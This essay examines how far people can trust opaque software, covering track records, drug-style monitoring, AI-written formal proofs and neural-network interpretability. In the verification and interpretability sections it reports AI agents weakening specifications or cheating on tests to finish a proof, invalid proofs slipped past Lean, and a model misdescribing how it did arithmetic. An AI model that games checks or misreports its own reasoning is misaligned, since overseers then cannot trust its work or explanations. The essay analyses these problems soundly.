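Some software is opaque because its makers keep it secret. The makers of COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, treat its formula as a trade secret. ProPublica was still able to compare its scores with what happened to people afterwards, and found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

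But knowing why an organisation built a system doesn't mean being able to predict what it will do. A hospital could publish its reasons for buying a network, the patients it tested the network on and the names of everyone who approved it, and still not know how the network would respond to images from a new scanner. Kroll accepts that trained systems are generally hard to understand, and he would often prefer careful experiments to an explanation of each decision. He argues that nobody has to use such a system. That is true, but London would answer that using an opaque system is sometimes a good choice because it saves more lives.

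Kroll would still reject some systems with good records. A credit model might learn that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. The rule could be accurate for all the bank's past customers, but wearing nice clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower who hears about the rule can dress well just to get a loan. He thinks the bank should reject the model for relying on clothes, however well it predicts. Bau gives much the same reason for wanting to see the rules.

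### Similar to what?

The main weakness of relying on a record is that it isn't always obvious which situations are similar to those where the software has worked. In stating their theory, Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all other things being equal, but they warn that a method with a successful history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

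Suppose a program has correctly predicted the outcome for 9,500 of 10,000 patients, or 95%. For 200 pregnant patients it was right 170 times, or 85%, and for six who were pregnant and had asthma it was right four times. A new patient is pregnant, has asthma and has caught a virus that appeared last month. The 95% comes from many patients, but most are unlike her. The six most similar patients are too few to show much, and none of them had the virus. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The program's record depends on which group she is placed in, and in an untested situation people don't know which group is the right one.

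People usually judge whether a new case is like earlier ones by knowing which features matter. A doctor ignores a patient's eye colour but pays attention to her pregnancy, because pregnancy affects breathing. But a program may respond to things that no doctor would consider relevant, as the X-ray networks did with the letters. To judge whether images from a new hospital are similar in the ways that affect the network's output, someone needs to know what the network responds to. People therefore can't infer much about a new kind of case from a record alone. They also need a rule they can understand, even if the rule is only that the letters make no difference.

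A person can discover such a rule without reading the network. The researchers who swapped the letters learned a lot about what their network relied on just by running it on altered images. Mangalam and Kiyono describe systems like this as opaque but "interrogable", and recommend changing one fact at a time, such as a blood-test result, to see whether the prediction changes. They add that it takes some understanding to know which questions to ask. Shen's argument works better as a claim that free interaction can produce understandable rules than as a claim that interpretability is unnecessary.

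### Watching after release

Medicine handles the same problem by continuing to collect evidence after a drug goes on sale. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 100 cases that doctors can report.

Aspirin shows how long it can take to discover a drug's possible harms. In 1980, 81 years after it went on sale, American researchers reported a link between giving it to children with flu or chickenpox and Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that damages the brain and liver. Neither the drug's long record nor Vane's 1971 discovery of how it works had revealed this link. After doctors and parents heard about it, reported American cases fell from a peak of 555 in 1979–80 to no more than 36 a year from 1987.

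Monitoring worked there partly because Reye's syndrome is rare, and it works less well for common problems. Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999, came out of research on the mechanism Vane had discovered, and was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It also raised the risk of heart attacks. But many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. Tens of millions of people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial with a comparison group had made the danger clear.

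In some ways software is easier to monitor than a drug. It can record every decision it makes, and a company can sometimes withdraw a faulty version within hours. Kroll recommends regular measurement to detect when the world no longer matches the assumptions behind a system. But such measurement requires knowing whether each decision was right, and the decision itself can make this impossible. If a bank's program refuses a loan, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a program warns of sepsis and the patient gets antibiotics and stays well, the warning may have been a false alarm or may have saved the patient's life.

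Monitoring also can't help the first people who meet a new situation, because it provides no information about that situation until someone has met it. This may be acceptable when failures are minor or happen one at a time, so that people can correct the software after the first few. It is much less acceptable when thousands of copies will meet the new situation at once, or when one failure could destroy a reactor. In those cases, the people in charge need a reason beforehand to expect the system to cope, and its past performance gives them one only if they know why the new case resembles the old ones.

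## Can a machine-checked proof take the place of understanding?

A mathematical proof can give people a reason to trust a program in situations where it has never run. The proof doesn't depend on a track record and can cover every possible input, and if a computer checks it, nobody has to read it. Such a proof seems to provide the assurance Bau wanted without the understanding he thought was necessary.

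Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that code meets a specification. The specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition describes what must be true when it finishes. The claim to prove, in a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969, looks like this:

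{precondition} program {postcondition}

For example, a bank's program might handle a withdrawal by subtracting the amount from the balance. The precondition is that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance, and the postcondition is that the new balance isn't negative. The proof takes one step, because subtracting a number from one at least as large never gives a negative result. If someone tries to withdraw £60 from a balance of £50, the precondition is false and the proof doesn't apply.

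Proofs about real programs can have millions of steps. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of built-in logical rules. By Rice's theorem, no tool can settle every claim about how programs behave by itself, but checking a proof is routine once someone has found it.

It doesn't matter who found a machine-checked proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for AI systems. If a system hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the system has to try again. He would much rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handcrafted code.

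### Sorting a list

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts whole numbers. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of whole numbers, and the postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. An AI system supplies a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and a checker would accept a very short proof that it does.

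Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program could return a row of zeros. If every number in the output also has to come from the input, the program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification needs to require that each number appear in the output exactly as often as it does in the input. If the output must also be in ascending order, the only acceptable answer for 3, 1, 3, 2 is 1, 2, 3, 3.

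One program that meets them starts with an empty output list and takes the input numbers one at a time. It inserts each number just before the first number in the output that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given 3, 1, 2, the output list becomes [3], then [1, 3], and then [1, 2, 3].

To prove that this always works, we show that for every k, after the program has taken k numbers, the output contains exactly those numbers, in order. This is true at the start, when k is 0 and the output is empty. Suppose it is true after k numbers, and the next number is x. The program puts x where everything to its left is smaller and everything to its right is at least as large, so the output is still in order. The program adds only x, so the statement is true after k + 1 numbers. When the input runs out, the output contains all of it, in order.

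This short proof covers every finite list, including lists too long for any computer to store. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester could conclude only that the program fails on at most about 0.1% of inputs like the ones tested. The proof leaves no failing input for an attacker to find, and it still holds if next year's lists are nothing like this year's.

But the guarantee covers only what the specification requires. This program can need around 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers and still meet the specification, which has no speed requirement. The specification also doesn't rule out emailing the list to a competitor.

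### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that proofs would never build confidence in software as they do in mathematics. On their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, generalise it and use it in their own work. A proof about a payroll program is long and tedious, so hardly anybody would do this with it.

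They also had practical objections. Programs inevitably change, and then somebody has to prove them correct again. The specifications of many real programs are very complex. And programs lack continuity, so one that differs only slightly from a verified program may behave quite differently.

The philosopher James Fetzer made another objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof is about an abstract machine, which carries out its instructions by definition. People know only from experience how a physical machine behaves, so no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs on one. The article infuriated many verification researchers, but its central point is hard to dispute. In 1994, for example, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processors got some divisions slightly wrong. A correct proof about a program that did division would not have protected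 its users from this error.

But Fetzer's objection applies equally to understanding a program. A person who knows exactly how the leap-year program works still has to assume that the processor can divide by 4. Chipmakers now prove some properties of their designs, so people have to rely less on experience, but a proof about a design can't rule out a manufacturing defect in a particular chip.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the 1979 paper when engineers are suddenly enthusiastic about verification, which he attributes mainly to AI. Agents write programs that people don't understand, so people need another assurance that the programs are correct. Agents also make proofs faster to produce and easier to fit into everyday software development. This greatly weakens the objection about change, because an agent can write a new proof when the program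 changes.

The objection about readers has weakened too. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and mathematicians examined it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles, later joined by Richard Taylor, took another year to close it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had written a version of the proof that a computer could check. It runs to 13 million lines, which no person will ever read, and the proof checker Lean accepted all of it.

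DeMillo and Lipton do not think a machine-checked proof can take the place of understanding. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this "industrial pollution". They think a proof is valuable because people can learn from it and reuse its ideas, whereas a proof that only a machine can follow conveys a single bit of information, whether it was verified.

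The argument that a proof should also provide understanding is stronger for mathematics than for software. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and Anthropic itself doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can read. A finance director who asks whether the payroll program can ever pay somebody twice only wants a correct yes or no, as long as she knows exactly what the answer covers.

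DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", because people will never finish refining the definitions. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is already a counterexample. But their concern about definitions is the part of the 1979 argument that has held up best. They give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

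V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had ordinary solids in mind and lacked the concepts to exclude the odd ones, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition that did. A checker would have been no help, because it takes the definitions as given.

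### Trusting the checker

If nobody reads the proof, trust in it depends on the checker. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified, so that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it. But DeMillo and Lipton recount that in the summer of 2026 some people got Lean to accept several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda, a separate program for checking Lean proofs, also missed the errors because it had some of the same flaws. Versions of a flight-control program written by independent teams can share flaws in much the same way.

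If a single false statement gets into a library of results that other proofs use, it can contradict a true one, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Somebody could then prove that 1 = 2, or that the sorting program works and also that it doesn't.

A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to be one that the checker misses. An AI agent that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to find such a mistake, whether or not this counts as cheating. Checking an agent's proofs is therefore closer to defending against an attacker than to catching careless errors.

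Still, people do far better to focus their attention on a checker than on millions of separate proofs. A checker is small, everybody in the field depends on it, and finding a fault in it brings brief recognition. DeMillo and Lipton are right that people have to examine something, but they can examine the checker, and one well-examined checker can then check any number of proofs that nobody examines.

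Critics of machine-checked proof also cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on trust. Thompson showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough, because the compiler might insert something harmful. A proof checker also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, but this objection applies equally to someone who relies on reading the code.

### The record of verified programs

The best-known verified program is CompCert, a compiler that translates programs written in C into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves as the original does. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

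In 2011 the computer scientist Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers by generating random programs and looking for wrong translations. They reported more than 300 bugs across the compilers, which included the most widely used ones. They found a few in CompCert early on. Some were in a part that the proof didn't cover, and others arose because the proof's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. They found no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding part.

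Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They discovered 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong answers. None were in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs had made false assumptions about the unverified code.

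More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a common compression program. The attempt exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

In these cases, proofs have been extremely good at removing errors from the code they cover, and the remaining errors have been concentrated in the proofs' assumptions. Those assumptions are therefore a sensible place to start when looking for errors in a verified system.

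### A hundred and twenty-three libraries

Until recently few projects could afford this. The microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. (A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for instance to open images or unpack files.)

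The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see if any make it crash. To fuzz a library, somebody first writes a short program that passes the input to it. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the verification project automatically turned these existing tests into specifications. A fuzzer checks one input at a time, whereas Claude had to prove that the library doesn't crash on any input.

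According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that each of 239 such test programs, once compiled, exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code).

Bau's example had only 1,000 bits of input. A 64 MB input has about 512 million bits, and the number of possible combinations has more than 150 million digits. The proofs cover every combination, so for this one property they fully resolve the problem Bau raised about the number of possible inputs.

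Trying to prove that software is correct is also a good way to find bugs. If some input crashes a library, you can't complete a proof that it never crashes, and the step that fails shows roughly where the bug is. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to both Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion, which looks too high. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for one program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and 239 programs of that size would need about 143 million lines. A person writing 100 lines every working day would take about 7,000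 years to write 180 million.

Claude's proofs cover the compiled instructions instead of the source code. Keles approves of this because nobody then has to trust the compiler, and one description of a processor can be used for programs in many languages. But each proof then applies to only one kind of processor. The project used RISC-V, a relatively simple design, and musl, a simple version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, repeats the project's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with glibc instead of musl.

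Strictly speaking, then, most users of the 123 libraries run programs that nobody has verified, though they still benefit from the bug fixes. Many crashes come from mistakes in the source code, which is largely the same for every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is probably good evidence, though not proof, that the x86 version is safer too.

Closing the gap is hard work. Leip contrasts the code each standard library uses to compare two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, while glibc's version for one modern x86 processor has 316. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved a security property of a complete program that uses glibc on x86. Their proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model they worked on and that nothing outside interferes with it. The proof also does not rule out a crash during startup, before the program's main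 part begins.

A larger limitation is that not crashing is a very weak requirement. The program that sorts every list by returning an empty one never crashes, and a library that opened a medical record and silently dropped half of it could also meet the requirement. The project went further for at least one piece of code, proving that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format. That proof depended on someone having already written the standard, and most software has nothing like it.

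### True and useless

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, distinguishes two ways a valid proof can mislead: the mathematical model doesn't match the program, or the specification doesn't match what people want. A proof checker can't detect either problem. When an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, errors in either can go unnoticed.

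A proof about a formal description of software may not apply to the code, because the description may not match the code. One research team asked Claude to write a formal description of how Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a well-known method called Raft, and Claude more or less reproduced the description of Raft in the appendix of the original paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

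A mechanical translation from the code avoids much of this, especially if somebody has proved the translator correct. A cheaper safeguard is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. (So testing comes back in, this time as a check on the proof.)

Specifications go wrong more subtly. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system added the condition that x is a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is already 9. Any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of the theorem.

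This is the same problem as the empty list, but much harder to spot, and it is common. In one study, an AI agent got 89.5% of a set of graduate-level statements into a form that Lean accepted, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, specifications written by AI systems sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed about a quarter of the failures. Agents that cheat on tests when the tests get in the way will probably do the same with theorems. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the claim.

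Runtime Verification sells expert help with specifications, so it has an interest in calling them difficult. But its evidence comes from other people's benchmarks, and the company considers AI-written proofs an excellent way to find bugs.

Keles, also an optimist about verification, thinks people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of a program were verified and under what assumptions. When only a few experts produced verified systems, their reputations and years of peer review gave some protection against trivial theorems. He guesses that AI has since increased the volume of such software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what reviewers can handle.

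He prefers tests in one respect, because a person can easily check a bug report. It concerns one input, and anyone can run the program on that input and watch it fail. A theorem is about all inputs, so a mistake in any of its definitions can invalidate the whole result. The comparison is fair only for tests that fail. When the tests all pass, people have to ask whether the inputs were representative and whether the developers had tuned the program to them, and those questions are no easier to answer than whether a specification is right.

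### What somebody still has to understand

Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem can be stated in one: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Lean confirmed that the proof was valid. Anthropic then used a separate tool to confirm that the statement Claude had proved was the same as the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. People could leave checking the proof to the machine because they understood the statement it was supposed to prove.

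The same division applies to software. "For any input under 64 MB, this program will not crash" is an understandable rule in Bau's sense. Someone who has never seen the code could use it to predict correctly that the program won't crash on an untried file under that size. They wouldn't know what else the program will do with the file, but Bau asks only that people understand some of the rules. A proof provides an understandable rule more than it replaces one, and it supports the rule better than reading code usually does.

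People therefore need to understand only what the theorem says, what its terms mean and what it assumes about the machine and the inputs. That is much less than the program, and far less than the proof, but it can still be demanding. Tolmach and Klaus list some decisions behind a proof about a queue that several parts of a program use at once, such as whether items must come out in the order they went in, and what happens if memory runs out. An outsider could read the finished theorem without realizing that anyone had made these choices.

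People can test their understanding of a specification much as they would test their understanding of a program, by inventing good and bad outputs and predicting which ones the specification will allow. Anyone who tried an empty list on the first sorting specification would have seen the problem within a minute. Checking whether any input satisfies the precondition would have exposed the flaw in the theorem about 3^x = 5.

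A proof also has an advantage over a record of past success when the world changes, because it states its assumptions. An engineer who moves a library from RISC-V to x86 can see from them that the proof no longer applies. But the list of assumptions may be incomplete, as the bugs in CompCert and in Fonseca's three systems showed, and a change in what people want may not violate any of them. For example, a proof that the automatic park gate stays shut for everything over 200 kilograms would still be valid if people wanted the gate to let an ambulance through.

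For some software, nobody can write the theorem to be proved. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats. Engineers can state exactly what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. A network that recognises dogs is like the seat. Somebody could prove that it never crashes, or that making one pixel slightly brighter won't change its answer for a particular photograph. But proving that it recognises dogs would require a postcondition that defines a dog in pixels, which nobody has.

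## Can understandable rules be found inside a trained neural network?

A network that recognises dogs must be doing something that separates them from everything else, even though nobody can define a dog in pixels. If people could describe that process in words, they could compare it with what they want, as they can with the code for leap years. Interpretability researchers study how trained models produce their outputs and try to find descriptions that people can understand.

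Bau had begun such work before he wrote his essay. In a 2017 study, he and his colleagues at MIT showed image-recognition networks thousands of pictures in which people had labelled the objects, and checked which objects made each neuron respond. (A neuron is one of the small calculations inside a network.) Many neurons matched a concept such as lamps or aeroplanes. Bau then studied networks that draw pictures. When he switched off the neurons for trees in a network that drew churches, the trees disappeared. By 2022 he was studying language models. He, Kevin Meng and others traced where a model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changed some of the model's numbers so that it put the tower in Rome. The edited model gave answers consistent with Rome even when the researchers reworded the question. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to one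 part of a model hardly helped them predict where an edit would work best.

An edit can therefore succeed even if the researchers' account of how the model works is wrong. A stricter test, the same one used for ordinary programs, is whether the account lets a person predict behaviour in cases that weren't used to develop it.

### Adding on a circle

The clearest success so far is a tiny network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. People do the same with a clock when they work out that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

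There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It quickly got all of these right but did badly on the rest, apparently because it had just memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so by then it must have had a general method.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They worked out that the network places each number on a circle. In a simplified version with only seven numbers, the number n sits n sevenths of the way round, at an angle of wn, where w is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 7.

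The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer, c, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c is the right answer.

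For 5 + 4, the right answer modulo 7 is 2, which scores cos(7 × 51.4°), or 1. The neighboring answers, 1 and 3, both score 0.62, so the gap is small. The network can widen it by adding the scores from another circle, on which each number is two sevenths of a turn from the next.

| Answer | Steps of 1/7 turn | Steps of 2/7 turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
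| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The real network used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If it used only the first circle, an answer 8 too high would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

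A pattern this neat might still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers altered the network to test this. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five circles' waves from its final scores, and its predictions improved slightly when they kept only those waves. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with short trigonometric formulas without affecting its accuracy.

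This account passes the test because it correctly predicted what would happen to the network after changes that had played no part in its training. But there are only 12,769 pairs, so anyone can check whether the network adds correctly by trying them all. It falls under the exception Bau allowed for a small set of situations that never changes. The study therefore shows that people can recover a rule from a trained network, but it doesn't show that they can do so when they need the rule to trust the network.

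The network's training is more relevant to Bau's argument. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's accuracy on new pairs stayed low, even though the circle method was already forming inside it. Someone measuring the waves could have seen this change when the tests did not show it. But the researchers knew which waves to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when accuracy would jump.

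Knowing the rule one network uses only partly helps predict the rule another will use. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced networks that did the same sum in quite different ways. A company that replaces its network with a retrained one can't assume that the old description still applies.

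Sometimes a network looks unreadable because people are using the wrong tool. When researchers looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime number, they found every frequency and concluded that the method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can rewrite them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents to get 3⁵, and look up the answer, 5. (The ordinary product is 12, and 12 − 7 = 5.) Arranging the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network is again adding on a circle.

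### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other used only the last digits and determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

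When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had used the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Both methods give 95, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. But they should go wrong in different ways. Schoolchildren often forget to carry, but 32 + 54 has nothing to carry, so someone who believed the model's description would expect few mistakes. Someone who knew about the estimate would realise that if it were ten too high or too low, the model could answer 96 or 76 instead of 86.

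The researchers' account also held up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. They found that in an academic citation, the model used its calculation for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, apparently to work out the year from the journal's volume number. Someone who had read only the model's description of carrying the 1 would have had no reason to look there.

The model had learned to add, and it had also learned from its training text how people explain addition, but nothing in its training ensured that the two would match. This problem isn't limited to arithmetic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) cites several studies in which language models' explanations, including the reasoning they write out before answering, often did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Such explanations may still have some value, since Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits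 Thread* lists an October 2025 study that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But people should treat a model's description of its own rules as a guess and check whether it predicts anything, which a bank fails to do if it asks its AI system why it refused a loan and simply files the reply as the reason.

### Describing a neuron

Working out how a network does one kind of sum took researchers a lot of manual effort, and a modern language model has more than a million neurons. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought that studying these neurons one at a time was hopeless, because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they did several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the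 idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a separate model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

Nick Cammarata helped establish this view while working at OpenAI, but he rejected it in October 2026, after moving to the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had misread their own evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars. He also trained a version of InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design. He found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

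A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these as two separate "poles". He roughly estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern networks.

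Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% figure too seriously, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy". With more training, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He thinks most neurons that seem polysemantic arise this way, by adding new jobs that make sense given what they first detected.

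That is convincing for someone who watches the neuron grow, but someone who sees only the finished neuron risks finding a connection between any two things after the fact. Prediction helps here too. If the cat and car neuron really detects a V shape, it should also respond to a suitable V in a picture with no cats or cars, a response we would have no reason to expect from a neuron for "cats and cars".

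In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran this sort of test on descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. So the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on neurons' strong activations, which are also easier to describe.

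AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of what made them fire. Tigges and colleagues gave each description to another AI model, the judge, and measured what it could do with it:

- The judge could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the judge's guesses, this undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
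- A model with the description could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% may overstate how well the judge would do in use, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In a million passages, it would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron fires and wrongly pick out 49,950 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its picks would be right.

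The most impressive result is that the description correctly predicted an extreme response to newly written text, which couldn't have been used to find the description. This result shows that the description captures what the neuron responds to most, but is weaker evidence about borderline cases. Someone could write a paragraph that strongly activates a neuron for Colorado without knowing whether the neuron will also respond to a mention of Wyoming.

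### From neurons to behaviour

The descriptions predict what a neuron will do, but Bau wanted people to predict what a system will do. Describing nine tenths of the parts doesn't mean that someone understands nine tenths of the system. A new employee might learn every clerk's job at a bank and still have no idea whether the bank will approve an unusual loan.

Several researchers raised similar objections to Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, also disputes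 the claim. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure concerns how models work, while Cammarata's concerns how many neurons a person can name.

The number of neurons is itself an obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), posted under the name inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of the neurons they had. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The study also calculated that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if a group of neurons that is always switched on is counted. The study is new and comes from a little-known group, which has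 asked Goodfire to point out any mistakes.

These figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each one in ten words would take 13 million words, more than twenty times the length of *War and Peace*, and would still leave out how the neurons affect each other. Like the JavaScript in the Teleport contest, a network could be too large to understand even if every neuron had an accurate label.

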